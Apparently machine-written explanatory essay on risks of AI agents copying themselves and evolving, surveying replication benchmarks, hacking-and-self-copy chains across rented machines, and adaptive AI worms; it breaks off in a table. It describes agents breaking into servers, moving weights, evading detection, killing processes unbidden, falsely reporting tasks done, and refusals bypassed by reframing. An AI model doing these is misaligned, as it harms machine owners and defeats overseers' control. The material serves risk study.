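# Risks from AI systems creating self-replicating or evolving subagents

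## From a single agent to a population that evolves

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and using the result to choose the next action. Like any other program, it consists of files, so an agent that can copy and start software can, in principle, copy and start itself. Agents also start other agents to help with a task, and some run procedures that generate many candidate programs and keep the best. In all these cases, one agent gives rise to many. If these agents differ, pass on their differences and survive at different rates, the population changes over time even if nobody plans it, a process biologists call evolution by natural selection.

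Such a process could spread traits that help a program persist, such as escaping its operators' notice, even though no developer wanted them. How serious this risk is depends on which files the copies inherit, whether those files ever change, and who or what decides which copies keep running.

### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The model becomes an agent when someone puts it in a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

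Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe that loop step by step in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, where they call the harness "scaffolding". The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model may write out some reasoning before writing the action it has picked. The harness reads that text and carries out the action, for instance by running a command on a virtual machine. It then adds the outcome to the prompt and calls the model again. Three of their four agents could also choose to delegate as an action, and the harness then started a subagent, which is an agent that another agent starts and instructs. The subagent began with a fresh prompt and could exchange messages with the agent that started it.

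Agents that share the same weights can behave quite differently, because many harnesses load persona files at start-up, which are short text files containing a particular agent's instructions, character and memory. An agent can edit these files in a second, while changing weights usefully takes a training run.

### What it takes to evolve

A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, with or without changes. It can depend on outside help, even though the word "self-replication" suggests otherwise. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no known organism builds itself from scratch. A virus relies entirely on its host's metabolism, and humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. An agent can therefore count as a replicator even if it depends on a data centre and somebody else's electricity.

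Replication doesn't amount to evolution, though. Sipper, in *Self-Replication*, reserves the word "reproduction" for the evolutionary process, with its mutation and variety, while conceding that most of the field uses the two words interchangeably. For the extra ingredients the usual reference is the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose summary Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

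1. Individuals in the population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

A population evolves while all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. The conditions carry over to software because they require neither a specific mechanism of inheritance nor scarce resources. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

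The replicators do not have to be alive. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. Copying errors produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a substance that slows RNA synthesis. With that substance in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, after 41 minutes one original molecule would become about 1,000 molecules, and one mutant would become about 1.5 million. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

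A replicator's fitness in a particular environment is the average number of descendants it leaves that can themselves reproduce. As Hintze stresses, offspring that cannot reproduce add nothing to later generations, so even a thousand broken copies of an agent add nothing to its fitness.

A population whose members vary and differ in success still won't evolve if none of those differences are inherited. In a hypothetical case, a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent, all with the same weights and persona files, to find and complete small freelance jobs. Over a day the copies drift apart because they deal with different clients and build up different notes, and some earn more than others. Every night the company wipes them all and restarts them from the master files. Monday's best earner therefore passes nothing on to Tuesday's copies, and the population wouldn't evolve even if the company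 ran it this way for ten years.

Now the company lets each copy edit its own persona files and keeps the edits overnight. It also deletes the 100 lowest earners each night and replaces them with duplicates of the 100 highest. One copy adds a line telling itself to quote a price within a minute of seeing a job. Suppose copies with this line always earn more than copies without it. Two copies have the line the next day, four the day after, and 128 after seven nights. After that, the cap of 100 duplicates a night slows the spread, but the line reaches all 1,000 copies on the sixteenth night, even though no engineer wrote it and possibly none has read it.

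Both changes were necessary. If the edits disappear at each restart, the copies that earn the most have no edits to pass on. If the company keeps the edits but never deletes or duplicates any copies, the copies grow more varied, but no variant spreads through the population.

### Three routes from one agent to many

In that case people did the copying. An agent can also produce a population by its own actions, and how it does so affects what can evolve.

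An agent may copy itself by putting its weights, harness and persona files on another machine and starting them. Hintze notes that copying a weight file is easy and exact, and that a model which replicates only this way therefore cannot evolve. For evolution to occur, something in the copied files has to change between parent and copy. The persona files are the obvious candidate, since the agent can rewrite them with almost no effort.

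Creating subagents works differently because the parent writes new instructions each time, which produces plenty of variation. Heredity is usually missing, since a typical subagent does its job, returns an answer and stops without starting others, so its fitness is zero. Subagents form an evolving population only if they start subagents of their own and pass on part of their instructions. A parent that keeps reusing whichever instructions worked best comes close to creating such a population, but the lineage (a replicator and all its descendants) then consists of pieces of text, and the subagents are only used to test them.

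The remaining route is evolutionary search, a procedure that varies candidate programs, scores them and builds the next round from the best. Here the agent oversees the evolution of something else. In Hintze's terms, the language model is the mutation operator, the source of changes, while an outside program does the copying. Selection can improve something without making it able to copy itself, as with the bus timetables that engineers have long optimised in this way.

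*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. It represents them as a branching tree of programs, in which each program proposes its successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Biological mutations are small and random, but a designed successor may have little in common with its parent after a single generation. We use "mutation" here to mean any inherited change between parent and offspring, whether random or designed.

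### A description that serves twice

Whatever the route, something has to carry traits from parent to offspring. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic in the 1940s, before biologists knew how DNA does this. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

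Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, escapes the regress with four parts:

- A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a given instruction describes.
- A copier, B, duplicates any instruction without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, has A build the new machine, then has B copy the instruction, inserts that copy into the new machine and releases it.
- The instruction, I, describes A, B and C together.

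The constructor reads the instruction as a set of orders, and the copier reproduces it as a string of symbols, so the instruction never has to describe itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls this "dual use" the fundamental aspect of the design.

Von Neumann wanted machines that could pass on mutations, so he set aside as trivial the way crystals make more of themselves as they grow. His design can pass on mutations because it uses the instruction both to build the new machine and as the original for a copy. An altered instruction therefore produces an altered machine, and the copier passes the alteration to the next generation. Most changes to the description of A, B or C would be lethal because they break the machinery of reproduction. So von Neumann also considered an instruction that describes an additional device, F, which plays no part in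 reproduction. A change to the description of F yields a machine with a different F that reproduces as well as before, and he called this the typical non-lethal mutant.

An agent's files fit the scheme fairly well. A computer can run them to produce a working agent or copy them byte for byte to seed another. A corrupted line in the code that launches new copies ends the lineage, while a new line about pricing jobs is a change to F that later copies inherit. Notes that exist only in a running agent's prompt are in effect part of the body, and disappear with it unless the agent saves them to a file that its copies will load. Hintze built a more literal version, in which a small language model writes a text that is both the program that trains its offspring and the data the offspring trains on.

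### Selection for the task and selection for persistence

The freelance company made a copy's fitness depend on its earnings, which is selection for doing a task well. Under selection for persistence, a trait spreads if it keeps copies running and multiplying, whatever else it does. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect that if AI systems replicate on their own, copies that are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will displace the rest. They assume that the copies differ in ways they pass on, which would not be true of exact copies.

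The one kind of selection can turn into the other without anyone giving up control. Suppose clients complain that agents vanish halfway through a job, and the company adds a sensible rule never to delete a copy that has unfinished work. One copy's persona file happens to include a line about always keeping one job open. That copy is now safe from deletion every night, however little it earns. One day, by luck, it ranks among the top 100, and the company duplicates it along with that line. Unless later edits remove the line, the number of copies that carry it can rise but not fall. Eventually every copy has a job open, so the nightly deletion removes none and selection for earnings stops, even though no agent has deceived anyone or left the company's servers.

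Harris proves a related result for a case that does involve deception. If real capability and fooling human evaluators both increase an AI's reproductive success, selection favours both. Harris suggests that it may help to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. But the company's rule was already objective, since it depended on whether a job was open. An objective score protects the company only if nothing else affects which copies continue.

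Much of the published dispute is about this question of control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone doesn't make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on which traits are rewarded and who decides what gets copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of very complex systems can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and such testing is poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry is right that the breeder's choices matter enormously, but the freelance company was the breeder throughout and still selected for something it had never chosen.

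### Ability and inclination

That company does keep one last resort, which is to stop paying for the servers. It loses this too if the agents can pay for servers themselves. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC Evals, later METR), gave this cluster of abilities the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. By their definition an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, without help:

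- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The team deliberately left off the list a system's ability to escape by stealing its own weights from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative after someone else had leaked or stolen the weights.

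"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude models of the time, on 12 tasks meant to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. That result is now out of date, but the decision to test the models' ability "rather than their inclination to do so" has held up better. The models often refused a task, and human overseers edited each refusal out of the model's text so that the run could continue. In one run, a simulated phishing attack on a consenting volunteer, the model refused ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions.

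Researchers now usually distinguish capability, whether a system can do something if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. One experiment can seldom measure both. Evaluators who count refusals as failures will underestimate what the same weights could do after someone has trained the refusals away, but if they override the refusals, they learn nothing about what the agent would do if left alone. Measuring propensity requires a different experiment, in which the agent has an ordinary job and an opportunity to copy itself, and nobody encourages or discourages copying.

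Agents can evolve without being able to replicate on their own or tending to try. The freelance agents had neither the ability nor the tendency, but the company copied them and they evolved. An agent that had every ability on the ARA list but always copied its files exactly would spread without evolving. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-replication seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they worry that selection outside human control could start from it.

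## Tests of whether models can copy themselves

Published tests of self-copying began in 2023, when agents completed only the easiest tasks. By May 2026, an agent had broken into another machine and installed a working copy of itself, and that copy had done the same. The success rates published in between are hard to compare because testers gave their agents very different amounts of help. Some supplied the login for the target machine, and some let the agent install a different model from the one it ran on. All of these tests measured capability, because the testers told the agent to copy itself, or to do one part of the job, and recorded how far it got.

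### Installing somebody else's model

The 2023 ARC Evals tasks included copying a model, but not the one that powered the agent. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent had to start a machine on Amazon's cloud service, move GPT-J, an older model with public weights, onto it, and get GPT-J running there with a harness around it. The GPT-4 and Claude models powering the agents stayed on their developers' servers.

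Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in a similar way in April 2024, and OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini the following winter. Their agents had to install Mistral-7B, another small public model. Both companies concluded that their models could complete only a few of the key steps.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan's team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted agents that copied themselves in full, so it mainly chose open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A copy of an agent built on a closed model still depends on the developer's server and stops when the developer switches that server off. The team used the same harness for all 32 models, which had between 1.7 billion and 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

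Each agent ran in a container, a sealed-off compartment of a server that behaves much like a separate machine. The testers told it to start a running copy of itself in a second container and gave it a passkey for obtaining that container, but no steps to follow. They also left some necessary packages off the software list in the agent's files, so the agent had to notice the omission and correct it. Agents with models above 30 billion parameters had two hours, and the others had 40 minutes. A trial counted as a success if the model and the harness were both running in the new container at the end and the copy answered a greeting.

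In ten trials per model, 11 of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The two best, built on Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, and one of these, Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded three times. Ten trials are too few to rank the models, because three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%. However, one clean success is enough to establish that copying happened.

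Pan and colleagues found that models with higher average scores on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, copied themselves successfully more often. The correlation was 0.69, and no model scoring below 39 ever succeeded. This suggests that copying needs no special training, only ordinary competence at running a computer from the command line. In one successful run, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B started with a vague three-step plan, added detail as it explored its own files, and finished after 32 rounds of the harness loop. Some agents also shut down other processes that were in their way, or searched the system for anything useful, without being told to. The team also tested harder conditions, such as missing software tools, a restricted network or too little disk space, and saw some successes.

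The main criticism is that the agent already had access to the target. The prompt contained the passkey to an empty container with a suitable processor, on the same physical server. The Fudan definition of self-replication only covers copying to a device the system "has access to". The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can install a copy, but not whether it can get access to a machine. The greeting is also a weak check, because it only shows that the copy is running. That the copy could copy itself in turn is only inferred from its having the same files.

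Pan and colleagues point out that their models ranked well below o1 and Gemini on public leaderboards, yet did what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported those models could not do. They conclude that the companies had failed to elicit their models' full abilities. This may be partly right, since a harness can make a large difference. But the companies had set different tasks. OpenAI's included handling a Bitcoin wallet, which is very different from using a passkey that someone has just supplied.

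### RepliBench and the sum of the parts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started from the question of what an agent would need in order to replicate across the internet without help. AISI's *RepliBench* breaks the job down with a method that engineers use to trace a failure back to the events that would cause it. The result is four domains:

- obtaining the model's weights from wherever the developer keeps them;
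- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power;
- replicating onto new machines;
- persisting there, which includes keeping access and avoiding recapture.

These domains contain 20 families of tasks. AISI reports 86 individual tasks in one place and 65 in another. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud account and passes email and text-message verification. In another, it has to move model weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. The Recursive Replication family tests whether an agent can install copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same. AISI ran all the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could.

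AISI tested seven models in the first round. The best, which later work identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a 7% success rate per attempt gives a pass@10 of 52%. This measure suits steps an agent can retry many times, such as installing software, better than steps where a failure may set off an alarm, such as stealing weights.

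The models were good at using well-defined interfaces such as cloud providers' websites. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at an identity check that required a fabricated selfie and a matching identity document.

Passing every component task would not show that an agent can replicate, and AISI explicitly does not claim that it would. If the steps are independent, an agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time will complete all eight in 43% of attempts. Component tasks also start from a state the testers have prepared, while in a continuous run each step starts from the state the previous one left, including any errors. A replicating agent would have to stay unnoticed throughout, which separate tasks can't measure.

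AISI mainly wants to use the benchmark to show what models can't do. If a model can't do the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, and a developer could cite this as evidence that the model is safe. This argument is stronger than inferring from success on the tasks that a model can replicate, but it assumes that the tasks cover the routes an agent might take. For example, an agent must pass an identity check to open an account and pay for servers, but not to break into a server that someone else is paying for. Some of the failures were also doubtful evidence of inability, because AISI saw models report a task as complete without having done anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, or notice that the environment was simulated and then refuse.

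AISI's latest scores are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

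An overall score can easily mislead here, because one step that always fails is enough to stop the whole process, however good the average looks. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark with five command-line tasks, produces a single "R-score" for overall replication ability and has the same drawback. (The R-score is unrelated to the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that one copy makes before someone removes it.)

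### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), at Palisade Research, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave the agent its own machine and connected it to a target running a web application with a deliberate security flaw. They told the agent which target to break into, but not what the flaw was, and instructed it to find login details and install a complete working model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests. The team did more than 1,000 runs, including later rounds and variations in wording.

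The team tested four open-weight models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. These are the results for the first target:

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs refused | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
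| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
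| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline percentages. This is the right choice for a capability test, but it greatly affects some models' scores. GPT-5.4 drops from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. The refusals may not offer much protection, however. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get around their refusals.

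The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, and it came almost entirely in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. In most runs it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, but the installed model answered in only six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. So within nine months, Claude models could usually complete the stage where AISI had found the models of summer 2025 weakest, at least on a cooperative machine.

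None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself. Their weights were on company servers, out of the agent's reach, so the testers stored Qwen3.5-122B's weights on the agent's machine for it to install. Air and colleagues use these runs to estimate what open-weight models might do once they are as capable. The runs are not evidence that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer. They also would not lead to a fast-growing population, because Opus 4.6 leaves a Qwen agent on the target, and that agent would attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities. It would not inherit the skill that produced the 81% result.

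The Qwen models had lower success rates, but they were copying themselves. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre processor that costs one to two dollars an hour to rent. The team describes it as matching GPT-5.4 because both reached 33%, but the comparison is loose because Qwen3.6-27B used a different harness, passed the copying to a subagent with a fresh prompt, and had a smaller file to move. The two rates come from 48 and 36 runs, so the true rates could also be quite far apart.

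Some models had trouble with that subagent. When Qwen3.5-122B had taken control of the target, it started a copying subagent in only half of the runs. The paper attributes most failures after that point to overlong prompts and timed-out transfers "rather than capability limits". This is generous, because keeping a long job within the available memory and time is a large part of an agent's capability. But the paper's explanation does suggest that a better harness could raise the success rates without any change to the model. The team had not tuned the harness or trained any model for the task.

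In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were publicly available and downloaded them to the target from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, rather than copying them from the original machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Blocking the transfer of weights between two machines would therefore not necessarily stop an agent built on a public model from copying itself.

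### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues tested for chain replication, in which a copy makes another working copy. After a successful run, they saved the exact state of the target, started it up as the new attacker and pointed it at another target with a different flaw. They call each round of break-in and copying a hop. At the second hop, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs (9%). At the third, it did so in 6 of 94 runs (6%), excluding 327 refusals.

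These rates apply only when the previous hop worked, because every run started from a successful copy. If each agent in the chain had one attempt and none refused, the chance of getting from the first machine to a third-generation copy would be 19% × 9% × 6%, or about one in a thousand. A real copy could keep trying for as long as it ran, so this figure doesn't estimate how such agents would spread. It does show that the success rate for one hop is a poor guide to the success rate for the whole chain.

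Agents took control of the target in 64% of runs at the first hop, 94% at the second and 96% at the third, so the copies had not become worse at breaking in. The losses came in moving the weights and starting the model, on machines configured by an agent rather than an engineer. Component tests leave out this untidy starting state, which seems to have measurably reduced success, but the targets also differed between hops, so the data can't separate the two effects.

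In most of these runs, the testers' software started the next hop. In a variant where the subagent had to launch its successor itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

The team then tried the whole chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine, with a single prompt. The agent broke into the next machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human involvement, and the team stopped the experiment while the last copy was still able to continue. The researchers had arranged in advance that each machine would find its next target under the same name, and a single chain can't show how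 often an attempt like this would work. But the experiment shows that a copy made by an agent can make another copy, which the Fudan greeting did not establish.

### The objection that the targets were easy

The Palisade researchers built their targets to be broken into, which is the obvious objection to their results. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts. Anyone who got into the application could find login details for the whole machine, which is rare in practice. The agent knew the target's name, and the target had the expensive processors and spare disk space that a large model needs.

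Air and colleagues concede all of this. They reply that other research already shows AI systems getting better at breaking into computers, and that their own contribution is to show what happens after the break-in. The step-by-step results partly support them. Opus 4 used the easy way in successfully every time but still nearly always failed at the copying, so the copying was a real test, and later models passed it.

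The 81% success rate still describes only targets that Opus 4.6 could take over 97% of the time. If it could take over only 5% of properly defended servers, and copying went as smoothly as in the lab, it would end up with working copies on about 4% of them. Copying might go less smoothly, because the larger Qwen model's weights come to about 119 gigabytes and defenders could notice a transfer of that size. The team thinks the main bottleneck outside the lab is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, but it did not test that step.

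### Smaller models on cheaper machines

A model that needs less hardware could get around the shortage of suitable servers. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers reported tests aimed at household devices such as Android TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

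The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the other results. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about 43 minutes. They also tested which models could complete the full copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that did, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

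Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He has a good case on hacking, because the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that this makes their result an upper bound. Kurtzer also has a point about self-replication, because the devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so the model stayed on a separate server throughout. Those trials would all have failed the Fudan standard, which requires a copy to do everything the original does and survive without it.

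The warning is about what smaller models may soon be able to do. According to Zhou and Freeman, models of up to 30 billion parameters can already carry out many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. AISI's caution about component tests covers this gap. The researchers roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, the copies would need to run on the devices and direct the next round of copying from there. The researchers think the copies would run slowly enough that their population could double only every few days.

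## How copies could spread and keep running

A copy that can make another copy doesn't necessarily start a growing population. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, will die out if each copy infects one new machine a month and administrators clean each infected machine within a week. The same holds for AI agents. Their success rate in a test matters less than how many chances each copy gets before someone stops it, which depends heavily on what the copy needs to run.

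### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, which for AI agents counts the working copies that one copy makes, on average, before its removal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy makes *n* attempts before its removal, then

R = *np*

and the population grows only if R is above 1. Take a success rate of 6%, which Air and colleagues measured at the third hop of their chain. Sixteen attempts give an R of 0.96 and seventeen give 1.02, so a copy needs at least 17 attempts. At 50% it needs three, because two attempts give an R of exactly 1, which only replaces the parent. A low success rate therefore offers little protection if a failed attempt costs the copy nothing.

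When R is below 1, the lineage dies out, though it may take a while. An original and all its descendants total 1/(1 − R) copies on average, or two copies when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9.

The number of attempts a copy makes to replicate depends on how long it survives. Suppose a copy makes four attempts a day, each with a 6% chance of success, for an average of 0.24 new copies a day. If defenders remove copies after two days on average, R (the average number of new copies each copy makes before removal) is 0.48, and the population shrinks. If they take ten days to remove copies of the same agent, R is 2.4, and the population doubles about every five days, assuming that removal is equally likely at any moment.

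Luck matters too while there are few copies. In the ten-day case, a line started by a single copy still has a 42% chance of dying out, because defenders may find that copy before it succeeds in copying itself. So one failed outbreak is weak evidence that R is below 1.

The formula assumes that later targets are as easy as the first ones, but copies tend to use up the easy targets first. It also treats removals as separate events, although one company's decision can stop every copy that relies on that company.

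Three kinds of replicator differ most in these respects:

| | Worm on captured computers | Small model on household devices | Agent that copies only its persona files |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to move | Harness, plus tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights | Harness, plus a few gigabytes of weights | About 50 kilobytes of text |
| Where it runs | Servers with large processors | Cheap gadgets, in groups if the model is big | Any small rented server |
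| Who pays | The machines' owners | The devices' owners | The agent, or whoever funds it |
| What it depends on | Vulnerable machines, some with suitable processors | Vulnerable devices that stay switched on | A hosting company, a model provider and usually a way to pay |
| Who can stop it | Administrators, network by network | Mostly householders, device by device | Hosts and providers, many copies at a time |

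### Worms that run on captured computers

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it targets. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gave it no extra training.

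The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Each of the 15 runs started with one agent on an attacking machine and lasted seven days without human input. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers couldn't rely on its logs alone. They also probed the machines directly and counted a success only where the logs and probes agreed.

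On average, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but the network had 33 machines, so the correct figure is 70.0%. They appear to have divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead, which gives 73.8%. Their other headline figure, copies on 61.8% of the network, is correct.

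A single attempt was much less reliable than these totals suggest. The agent gained full control in 44% of attempts, and two-thirds of the failures came from badly formed attack code rather than a wrong plan. Once it had control, it installed a working copy 88% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a *p* of about 0.39, so three attempts per copy are enough to push R above 1. Failure on a difficult machine was rarely final, because another copy could try again later.

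The 88% depends heavily on the expert engineering in the harness. On its own, the model kept making errors when it set up its software on unfamiliar machines, so the team built tools to handle the routine parts of installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. This is a reasonable design for a worm, since every copy gets the same tools.

What R do these runs imply? Suppose each copy makes R copies, so that the generations contain R, R², R³ and so on. An R of 1.5 over five generations gives

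1.5 + 2.3 + 3.4 + 5.1 + 7.6 ≈ 19.8

which is close to the 20.4 machines the worm reached. A geometric fit therefore puts R at about 1.5. That looks like the start of an epidemic, but there are several reasons not to carry the number over to the outside world.

The most basic limitation is that nobody removed any copies. R counts the copies made before removal, but in this experiment each copy ran until the researchers ended the test. A shorter test would have given a smaller total, and defenders removing copies from machines would have lowered R further.

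The network was also very small, with only 33 machines. At an R of 1.5, the sixth and seventh generations would bring the total to about 48. By direct count, the original agent and its 20.4 copies made 20.4 copies, an average of 0.95 each. Any finite family tree gives an average below 1, because every copy has one parent and the youngest copies have no offspring yet. So the R of 1.5 describes the shape of the tree in these runs.

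The population grew linearly at first and then more slowly, whereas unchecked reproduction at a constant R would have made growth accelerate. The shortage of easy machines explains the slowing. All the copies shared a pool of processors, which may explain the linear start, since a second copy that shares the first one's computing time doesn't double the rate of attack.

The targets also made copying easier. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in twenty had been vulnerable and the agent had chosen targets at random, *p* would have dropped from 0.39 to about 0.02, and a copy would have needed 52 attempts. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats remarks by Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who likened the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the agent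 to do worse in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring".

Guan and colleagues accept most of this. They make a narrower claim, that the experiment shows a worm can use reasoning to break into varied machines, copy itself there and run its model on stolen hardware. The main runs didn't fully test the last part, because the model was already running on the shared pool. In a separate test that did, the worm installed both itself and its model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

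Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable processor. A copy on any of the other 28 had no model of its own and sent its questions to a copy that did. This lets the worm run on very modest devices, but it also makes the worm depend on the few machines that run the model. If defenders disabled all of those, the remaining copies would have nothing to direct them, so the paper's claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm is too strong.

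Finding those machines would take time, but the worm's slowness helps defenders. It needed hundreds of model calls per target and took about five days to reach half the network. WannaCry, a conventional worm with one fixed attack, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. Faster hardware will shorten the five days, and patching helps less against a worm that can change its approach. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given published descriptions of these flaws, the agent still succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

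Suitable processors are fairly common. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years, most of them with enough memory for this model. Nobody has measured how many of these an attacker could reach.

### Small models on household devices

There are far more television boxes and routers than data-centre processors, and their owners pay them much less attention. The study by Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence about such devices, and the differences are easy to lose in a headline. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), gives the fullest account of which model did what:

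| Part of the study | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 TV boxes | 0.39 tokens a second | Real devices, but people did the set-up |
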